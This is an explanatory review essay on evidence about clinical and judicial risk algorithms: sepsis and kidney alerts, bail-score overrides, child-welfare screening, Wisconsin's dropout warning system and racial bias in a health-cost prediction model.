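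Hospitals can send a warning to someone who can act on it immediately. In a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis, half of the warnings appeared as a flag in the record and went automatically to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with these warnings and 3.0 hours under standard care, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The trial can't show whether the flag or the pharmacist made the difference, because patients got both or neither. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes this trial and another in a Thai hospital, where an alert with an AUC of 0.93 reduced the median time to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. The Thai hospital already treated patients so quickly that even an excellent model could save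 little time.

Another option is to require two people to respond together. At Stanford Hospital, a deterioration model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures. When the score reaches 65 out of 100, the model alerts the nurse and the physician, who are supposed to meet and work through a checklist, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. About 20% of alerts at that threshold were correct. The hospital had chosen a high threshold, which keeps the number of meetings manageable but meant that the model missed about 80% of the patients who deteriorated.

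Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California use a model to identify patients who are likely to deteriorate within about 12 hours. Its alerts go first to nurses working remotely, who review the patient's record before contacting the hospital's rapid-response team, so ward staff don't see the raw alerts. Escobar and colleagues evaluated the programme in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020). Because it reached 19 hospitals at different times between 2016 and 2019, they could compare patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals that had the programme with similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days of crossing the threshold were 16% lower in relative terms where the programme was running, with a margin of error from 10% to 22%.

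The Kaiser study is stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison, because the group with the programme includes every patient who crossed the threshold, whether or not staff responded quickly. Its main weakness is that Kaiser did not randomise the order in which hospitals started the programme, and care may have been improving for other reasons as the programme spread. The study also measured the combined effect of the model, the remote nurses and the response teams, so a hospital that bought only the software should not expect the same benefit.

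At Duke University Hospital, nurses had to do a lot of persuading to make a similar arrangement work. Rapid-response nurses watched a screen of patients flagged by a model called Sepsis Watch, and phoned the emergency doctor responsible for each high-risk patient. Elish and Watkins studied the system's introduction through fieldwork and interviews for *Repairing Innovation* (2020). A nurse might be calling a busy doctor about a patient she had never seen, based on a score she couldn't fully explain. Because nurses normally take orders from doctors, the call could also seem like a challenge to the doctor's judgement. The nurses learned to read the patient's chart before calling, so that they could give clinical reasons, and to choose their moment and tone. A model's AUC doesn't measure this work, but if a hospital doesn't give nurses time for it, doctors may stop listening to them.

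### A correct alert that may have done harm

All these systems often gave staff wrong predictions. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) largely avoided that problem by testing a pop-up that flagged injury that had already happened. The alert used a standard rule based on the rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. About 15% of hospital patients have acute kidney injury, and clinicians record fewer than half of the cases, so it seemed reasonable to expect that alerting doctors would help.

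The researchers randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For about half, the pop-up appeared whenever a clinician authorised to order treatment opened the patient's record. Once that clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up stopped for 48 hours. For the other patients, the software recorded the alert without showing it. The pop-up linked to a menu of tests but gave no advice specific to the patient. Pharmacists did not receive it, and neither did nurses who were not authorised to order treatment.

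| Result | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 34.8% | 38.4% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Kidney injury recorded in the patient's notes | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Injury worsened, dialysis or death within 14 days | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Death within 14 days, four teaching hospitals | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Death within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 8.6% | 15.6% |

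Doctors noticed the alerts and did slightly more, but patient outcomes were no better overall. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the group with alerts, compared with 33 in a group of almost the same size without them.

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.003). The death rate without the alert also matched the rate at those hospitals two years earlier, so the comparison group's death rate was not unusually low. But Wilson and colleagues had planned to examine each hospital separately, and decided to divide them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. The non-teaching hospitals contributed only 765 patients. Adjusting for differences between the alert and comparison groups also reduced the increase in the risk of death from 82% to 58%.

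The researchers could not find what caused the deaths. Extra fluids could have overloaded some patients, but accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths. Neither did drugs, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts competing for attention. The researchers suggest that alerts may have distracted staff from more urgent problems or pushed them to do something unnecessary, perhaps for fear of being sued. Teaching hospitals may also have better safeguards against mistakes such as wrong drug doses. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis for further research, which seems right, but it is still a good reason to check alerts for harm at each hospital. The trial's safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial but did not look at the hospitals separately.

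Alerts that give more specific advice may work better. In Wilson's next trial, with more than 5,000 patients, alerts flagged people with kidney injury who were taking a drug that could make it worse. Zoler (2022) reports in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that doctors stopped more of these drugs and that outcomes improved in one subgroup. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts, though the injury was less likely to get worse.

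### The largest randomised test of a sepsis alert

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, December 2024) reports a similar trial of a sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used a simple rule, not a trained model. It fired if a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state within 12 hours. The software ran on every ward from the start with its alerts hidden. The wards then made the alerts visible in stages, in random order, until every ward showed them, a design called a stepped-wedge trial.

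The table shows the main results for 60,055 patients, taken from a summary by Critical Care Reviews. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with visible alerts, after adjusting for differences between wards and periods.

| Outcome | Alerts hidden | Alerts visible | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.85 |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.86 |
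| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.24 |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 3.6% | 4.5% | 1.20 |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.30 |

The trial found a 15% relative reduction in deaths after statistical adjustment, but the raw death rates were almost identical. In a stepped-wedge trial, the patients with visible alerts mostly arrive later, and this one ran from October 2019 to July 2021, across the first waves of Covid-19. Among patients with visible alerts, 11.8% had Covid when they were admitted, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more of them had weakened immune systems. They would probably have died more often without the alerts, so the raw comparison is biased against the alerts and needs adjustment. The adjusted result, however, depends on whether the statistical model correctly estimated how much the pandemic changed the risk of death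 on each ward.

The benefit is also larger than one would expect from the changes in treatment. If the adjusted figure is right, visible alerts prevented about 165 deaths. On the wards with visible alerts, 4,299 patients triggered one, so that is nearly four deaths prevented for every 100 of them. For every 100 patients who triggered an alert, about eight more got fluids within 12 hours and about nine more got new antibiotics during their time on the ward. Earlier treatment of patients who would have been treated anyway could explain some of the lives saved, but the trial's estimate may still be too high.

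Nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and physicians for 72%. The increase in *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, is consistent with some of the extra treatment being unnecessary. But new infections with drug-resistant bacteria became less common, so the evidence on overtreatment is mixed. This trial is the best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives on ordinary wards, but I would not be surprised if a trial outside a pandemic found a much smaller effect.

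### What reviews conclude about deaths

Reviews of sepsis alerts disagree about mortality, largely because they include different studies. AHRQ's review covered research published up to August 2023, so it doesn't include the Saudi trial. It found no demonstrated effect in adults on deaths, length of stay, or the speed and completeness of treatment, and rated the strength of the evidence as low or insufficient. Alerts could still help, since weak studies can easily miss a real benefit.

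*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* is much more positive. Across 18 studies, alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality (margin of error 9% to 29%). Alerts may work better in emergency departments because many patients arrive with untreated sepsis. Wong and colleagues also found that Epic's revised model performed better at hospitals where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department.

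The choice of studies could also explain some of the disagreement. AHRQ found 36 simple before-and-after studies and left them out of its conclusions because they had no separate comparison group. Hospitals often introduce an alert as part of a wider campaign against sepsis, with new training and treatment protocols, so a review that gives weight to before-and-after studies will tend to find larger benefits.

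There is less evidence about machine-learning alerts. Raszke, Giebel and colleagues, in *Patient Benefits in the Context of Sepsis-Related AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, are optimistic about their potential, but 13 of the 20 quantitative studies they found were retrospective, and they did not assess the studies' quality. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies. Three measured what happened when clinicians used the alerts on real patients, and the other eight reported only how well the models predicted.

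## When people override a score, are they usually right?

In the most thorough study of judges' overrides, about nine in ten judges would have made more accurate bail decisions by following the risk score, while the rest did better than the score. Some other studies are more favorable to human judgment. Following the PSA every time would have made the Dane County judge less accurate, and Allegheny County's screeners often departed from scores that were wrong because of a computer fault.

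An override can improve a decision if the person has relevant information that the model doesn't use. For example, a judge may have read that the defendant threatened a witness, which is not one of the nine facts the PSA uses. An override can also make a decision worse if the judge reacts to the defendant's race or appearance, or is in a bad mood. Court records show only that the judge departed from the recommendation, not her reason for doing so.

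A judge may also accept the prediction but want to jail fewer people than the recommendation implies. She is then disagreeing with the threshold rather than misjudging the risk, so a fair test of overrides has to separate the two.

### Grading 62 bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge had a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 always led to a recommendation to detain, which happened in 16% of cases. The report also included information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from the pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing,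 which lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended.

Judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. (The researchers counted defendants who could not pay their bail as detained.) The two kinds of override nearly cancelled out, so judges detained 17% of defendants, about as many as the algorithm recommended.

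The researchers graded each judge on her misconduct rate, the share of her released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They compared it with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. At a release rate of 84.5%, for example, they estimate that the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 13.8%. If a hypothetical judge released the same share of defendants and had a misconduct rate of 17%, her overrides made her decisions less accurate. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks them in the same order, would match the algorithm's rate, so she would not be graded worse for releasing more people.

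The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers estimated this by comparing judges who work the same kind of shift, who get similar defendants because cases are assigned almost at random. Suppose that among low-score defendants, judges who release 80% have a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 13%. If the trend continues, a judge who released all of them would have a rate of 14%, so 14% is the estimate for the whole low-score group, including those in jail. The researchers repeated this for a range of score cutoffs. Without the comparison between judges, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

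They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, give or take about 12 percentage points. Defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the average judge than under the algorithm. The table converts the averages into approximate numbers of people.

| Per 100 defendants | Released | Released and misbehaved | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 83 | 13.2 | 15.9% |
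| Algorithm, same number released | 83 | 11.2 | 13.5% |
| Everyone released | 100 | 14.7 | 14.7% |

The study also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points. The table implies that only about 9% of jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released, compared with 16% of those judges did release, which would mean that judges on average jailed the safer people. But the estimated misbehavior rate if everyone were released could be off by two points in either direction, so the true figure for jailed defendants could be as high as 20%.

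Angelova and colleagues also estimate that the city could lower the misconduct rate among released defendants by releasing everybody. But the number of people who miss court or have a new arrest would rise, from about 13 to 15 in every 100 defendants.

The main result holds up better. When the researchers relied less on extending the trend and used worst-case and best-case assumptions for the remaining people, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Different aims are also unlikely to explain the result. The law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, because the more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial gaps.

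### What the better judges noticed

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded histories. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict who would do well, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges are not just luck.

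To find where the two groups differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a second model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. Both imitations did slightly worse than the algorithm, by about the same amount. The better judges were more accurate than their imitation, and the other judges were less accurate than theirs. The groups therefore seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

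The less accurate judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact is a good predictor of misconduct. They also gave too little weight to a charge of violence against an adult and to the pretrial officer's warnings, both of which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the more accurate ones put more weight than the others on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances when considering money bail, and less on race.

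Some judges also released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually another judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Over the next four shifts, release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points among the less accurate judges but did not fall among the more accurate ones. Across all judges, the fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. The misconduct rate hardly changed, so in detaining more people, the judges don't seem to have picked out the riskier ones.

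The better judges also used different release conditions. For defendants with the same score, they set money bail about 10 percentage points less often, and more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim. Some of their success may be due to these conditions rather than better predictions. If a treatment order keeps a man out of trouble, the judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she predicts no better than her colleagues. The study's grades cannot separate the effect of good predictions from the effect of useful conditions.

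### Judges who refuse to release

RAND researchers Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) also found that overrides added little. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, they looked only at cases where a tool recommended release. They report that 15% of judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed them released over three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, but defendants in both groups reoffended at the same rate.

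The comparison covers all the defendants assigned to each judge, including the ones she jailed. Stricter judges should have had an advantage, because people in jail have little chance to commit new crimes outside it. Either most of the extra people they jailed would not have reoffended, or jail only delayed their offences or made later ones more likely. In either case, the refusals did not measurably improve safety. This conclusion assumes that both groups of judges had similar defendants, which may not be true, because the area a judge represents helps predict how often she follows the tool.

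Judges who refused to release someone often did so because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did. The score is already largely based on criminal history, so a judge who sees a moderate score and then treats the defendant as riskier because of their record is counting that record twice.

Judges in New York City seem to do the same. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* finds that judges were more likely to accept a recommendation of release without conditions if the person had no prior warrants, even though the recommendation already took criminal history into account. In violent felony cases with that recommendation, judges followed it for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. The analysis links these gaps to judges overrating risk factors that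 are correlated with race. A judge's overrides can therefore widen a racial gap even if she makes the same decisions for Black and white defendants with the same record.

Harsh overrides can also prevent a reform from working. *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* found little evidence that detention became shorter or that more people were released without money bail after a large county in the south-eastern United States adopted a tool. Judges there often replaced the tool's recommendation with something more punitive, particularly for Black and Latino defendants.

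### Why the Dane County judge did better

The Dane County and mid-Atlantic results need not conflict, because the two studies grade judges differently. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with a recommendation that was usually harsher when the two disagreed. The Dane County judge may therefore have been right about how many people needed cash bail without being better than the PSA at identifying them.

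The tools also differ. The mid-Atlantic city built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. The PSA was based on national data, and in Dane County the rates of missed hearings and new crime rose only modestly with its scores, so a judge who departed from it gave up less predictive information.

The Dane County judge also had the police officer's sworn account and heard from the lawyers, while the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing began. More information about a case can help a judge notice something that matters, but it can also distract them.

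The Dane County result may also depend on who the judge was. If one judge in ten beats the algorithm, a study of a single judge will sometimes involve one who does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that comparisons throughout this literature may reflect the particular instrument tested, so neither result can be generalized to all judges and algorithms.

### Screeners who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers check whether workers notice when a score is wrong. During the screening tool's first 17 months, some database searches returned zero for facts that were in the family's records, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Most displayed scores were correct or close, but some were far off.

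Screeners investigated 66% of the families whose displayed score called for an investigation by default. When that score was wrong and the correct one would not have called for an investigation, they investigated 57%, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to leave any of these families alone.

Screeners were better still at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the default, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

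De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners succeeded mainly because they could still open the family's records and see facts the software had missed. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. It is unclear whether people who start the job with a score would do as well.

The study is good evidence that experienced workers can catch a score based on missing data. It is weaker evidence that they are right to override a score that works properly, because a score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the model should have displayed. A screener who read the full record and concluded that the family was at high risk was agreeing with the score the model would have produced from complete data.

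Some of the mismatches may also make the screeners look more skilled than they were. Information about a case changes over time, such as when officials identify a different adult as the perpetrator, and the recalculated scores could include those changes. If an investigation turned up new facts that raised a family's recalculated score, the screener would appear to have spotted the risk earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have affected scores much less than the fault did.

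Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study that found a different pattern among Maryland judges who were given wrong sentencing recommendations because of human error. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but more often followed mistakenly light ones for violent offences. The direction of error that people tend to miss therefore seems to vary with the job.

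### How doctors combine a model's estimate with their own

A doctor who disagrees with a model can combine its prediction with her own judgment. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well professional radiologists do this. The experiment varied whether they had an AI prediction and whether they had contextual information about the case that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average.

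The researchers blame two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading. As an invented example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that should multiply the odds by nine, which makes them even, a 50% chance. If the AI then gives a negative result that should divide the odds by nine, her estimate should return to 10%. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight might divide by only three and end up at 25%.

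The second mistake matters when the radiologist and the AI agree. If the AI gives a positive result that would also multiply the odds by nine, a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence will go from 50% to 90%. But if the AI's result is based on the same shadow, it adds no information and she should stay at 50%. The bail judge makes a similar error when he adds a defendant's record to a score that already includes it.

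Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign each case to either the AI or a human alone than to a human with the AI's help. This is a laboratory result about reading images, so it may not apply in a ward or a courtroom. But it explains how a person who has useful private knowledge could do no better with an accurate model than without it.

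Doctors may override a model less as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients differed greatly, some of them must have been rejecting too many flags or accepting too many. Patient mortality did not change as agreement with the AI grew, so it gives no sign of harm, but it is too crude a measure to show whether each rejection was correct.

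Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) examines how emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack. The doctors tested many patients whom a model rated as low risk, and these tests found little. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died. One apparent reason was that doctors paid too much attention to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. The doctors did not have the model's estimates, so they were not overriding them. The study shows how often doctors are wrong when they depart from predicted risk, but doctors who can see a score might have better reasons for departing from it.

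The evidence is mixed on whether doctors are right to depart from treatment guidelines. According to Angelova and colleagues, one study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, found that measurable differences in how patients benefit from treatment did not justify most departures. Another found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

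### Overrides with other purposes

A judge may override a risk score even when she believes it is accurate. Virginia's judges, for example, were lenient towards young defendants whose predicted risk was high. If overrides are measured only by rearrests, this kind will count as a mistake, even though the judge may have expected the rearrest.

Judges also think about how their decisions will look. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, and watched some of the hearings. Many doubted the scores' accuracy but used them anyway when doing so helped justify a decision.

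Lack of time was one reason to use a score. One judge explained that he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score to see if he agrees with it. But when he has just run into court without reading the file, and so is least able to check the score, he goes straight to the number.

When judges rejected a score, they often said that it missed or exaggerated something. One judge routinely dismissed high scores that she thought were due to old convictions, and gave the example of a 62-year-old arrested with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. Esthappan later watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing his client's low score. The judge ordered the man detained because he had used a high-capacity magazine in his gun, a factor the score didn't include. Both are reasonable grounds for an override, but the interviews can't show whether such decisions turned out well.

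The judges also feared bad press. In one county they spoke of a "newspaper rule" against making a decision today that could put them in the paper tomorrow. One judge admitted that when a victim wants someone locked up, he sometimes cites a low score to justify release. When following a score would have been politically risky, judges would say "despite" the score and give their own view of the case. Esthappan argues that a judge can suffer politically for releasing someone against the score if the release goes badly, but not for jailing someone against it.

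That imbalance would explain why judges reject so many recommendations to release people. It fits less well in the mid-Atlantic city, where judges released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Esthappan also concludes that judges mainly use scores to legitimise punishment. The interviews don't fully support this, since some of the judges' examples involve leniency.

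If judges cite a score mainly when it supports a decision they have already made, court transcripts will make scores seem more influential than they are. A judge who cites a low score when releasing someone might have released him without it.

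## Why can an accurate prediction fail to improve outcomes?

Judges, doctors and teachers could follow an accurate risk score exactly as its designers intended and still achieve very little, because the score estimates what will happen to a person, while they need to know how much an action would change that.

### Choosing people by risk or by benefit

In an invented example, an agency has enough staff to help one of three groups of 100 people.

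| Invented example, 100 people per group | Bad outcomes without help | Bad outcomes with help | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Medium risk | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Low risk | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agency prevents 3 bad outcomes if it helps the people with the highest predicted risk, and 15 if it helps the people who would benefit most. A more accurate model would not close this gap, because the ranking by risk is already correct.

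Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, write the two policies as different rules. Let Y(0) be 1 if a person would have the bad outcome without help and 0 otherwise, let Y(1) be the same with help, and let X be the recorded facts about the person. An agency that targets risk helps people whose chance of the bad outcome without help, E[Y(0) | X], is above a threshold. An agency that targets benefit uses the expected reduction in that chance from helping, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. In the example, the high-risk group has a risk of 0.60 and an expected benefit of 0.03, while the medium-risk group has a risk of 0.30 and an expected benefit of 0.15.

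The two rules often pick the same people. If help cut everyone's risk by a quarter, it would prevent 15 bad outcomes in the high-risk group, seven or eight in the medium-risk group and about one in the low-risk group. Cholesterol drugs seem to work roughly like this. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), doctors expect preventive treatment to help everyone somewhat, but people at high risk of heart disease the most. The rules pick different people when those at highest risk are too ill, or have too many other problems, for the available help to make much difference. And if an action hardly affects anyone, as bail may hardly have affected defendants' behaviour in Dane County, no way of ranking people will achieve much.

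Agencies usually target risk partly because it is easier to estimate than the benefit of help. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, so estimating the benefit requires a trial, or a comparison of similar people whom officials treated differently. Simpler comparisons can mislead. In the Utah bail trial cases where judges did not have the PSA and it would have recommended release, 9.8% of released defendants had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Imai and colleagues stress that these raw figures don't measure the effect of cash bail. Judges may have chosen it for riskier people, as with jail in Virginia.

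A group's average can also hide harm to some of its members. If help reduces the number of bad outcomes in the high-risk group by three, it may have prevented five and caused two. Imai and colleagues call cases where help causes the bad outcome "backlash".

An agency may still choose, for moral reasons, to help the people at highest risk. Many American homelessness services decide who gets housing support first using a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which is meant to measure a person's chance of becoming homeless again without that support. Raji and colleagues accept that protecting the worst-off is a good reason to use such a measure, even if the same money would prevent more homelessness elsewhere. They object to agencies making this choice by accident, by adopting whatever tool already exists.

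### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin built an accurate model but did not tie its predictions to a particular action. In 2012, the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each student's chance of graduating on time, as a score from 0 to 100, in the years before high school. It used more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, family income and race. School counsellors mainly used the results to decide which new high-school students to look at first. The department recommended starting with students labelled high risk but did not require it. A school might respond with tutoring, counselling or something else.

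Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. The AUC was 0.80, better than the published figures for most court instruments. Students graduated more often than their scores implied, but the scores ranked them in roughly the right order.

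The researchers tested whether the high-risk label helped students by comparing those just above and just below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. DEWS gave each score a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and labelled a student high risk only if the score plus this margin was below 78.5, so the threshold was a score of about 75.5. The comparison covered 1,888 students within about a point of the threshold, all in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

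Students with the high-risk label were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, with a margin of error from −2.0 to 11.6 points. At the border between low and moderate risk, the estimated benefit was 2.2 points, with a margin from −2.7 to 7.1. A five-point gain would be valuable, since it is about the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles, but the data are consistent with no gain. The design also could not detect any benefit to students with much lower scores, whom a counsellor might have noticed regardless of the label.

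Randomised trials of similar systems have also been disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 schools in three Midwestern states, where chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grades did not change. Those schools had a lot of trouble putting the system into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

The researchers suspect that Wisconsin's schools lacked the guidance and money to effectively help the students labelled high-risk. They didn't observe what schools did for these students, so this is a guess. It is a reasonable one, because a counsellor with 40 high-risk students and no tutors to offer them has little use for a more accurate list.

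### Did schools need a score for each student?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state could have identified the students who needed help without individual scores. They trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as a school's average maths score or a district's median income. They tested both on about 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% each model ranked most at risk, the same share that DEWS labelled high risk.

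| Riskiest 11% of students according to each model | All facts | School and district facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

The school-level model did nearly as well because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and within a school, a student's recorded characteristics are only weakly related to graduation.

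The researchers argue that the remaining difference does not matter. Suppose an intervention raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points. A student who already had a 98% chance could gain at most two points, but neither list contains many such students. Helping 1,000 students from either list would therefore produce about 50 more graduates.

This argument assumes that help works equally well for both sets of students, which nobody has tested. If help instead enabled one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, it would produce about 49 extra graduates per 1,000 students on the individual list and 40 on the school-level list. But the students on the school-level list have better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help. The study shows convincingly that individual data added little to the state's ability to find students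 at risk, but its claim that the two lists would lead to equal gains is more speculative.

Targeting schools would miss struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the students in the test were not on the school-level list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating on time. But a state can do things for a whole school that it can't do for one student, such as reducing class sizes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that a warning system based on schools or districts would be "much more actionable".

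Labelling individual students had other drawbacks. At the same actual graduation rate, white students tended to have lower scores than non-white students, so a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached equally at-risk non-white students later. Among students who graduated 80% of the time, for example, white students scored around 35 and non-white students closer to 60. The scores were nevertheless closer to the truth for non-white students. Some former students also found the labels insulting. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes one who said that calling children high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance".

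In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the DEWS scores while it explored tools that would better meet schools' needs. In 2024–25, on-time graduation reached a record 92%, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. That rate is weak evidence about the effect of withdrawing DEWS, because most of those graduates would have been in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the system was still running.

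### Predicting cost to find the sick

A model can also accurately predict a target that is a poor substitute for what the agency cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the theory that sicker patients cost more.

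Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile for it. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

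Health systems spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care. In the study, care for Black patients cost more on average ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for white patients), but they also had more chronic conditions (1.9 compared with 1.2). Spending per condition was roughly $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. A model that predicted these costs perfectly would have reproduced this difference in spending. Ordinary validation could easily have missed the problem, because cost looked like a good substitute for health by some measures of accuracy.

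The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* wrongly reports the second figure as the share of Black patients who should have qualified. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so 46% of them would be more than 5% of all patients, and the programme automatically accepted only the top 3%.

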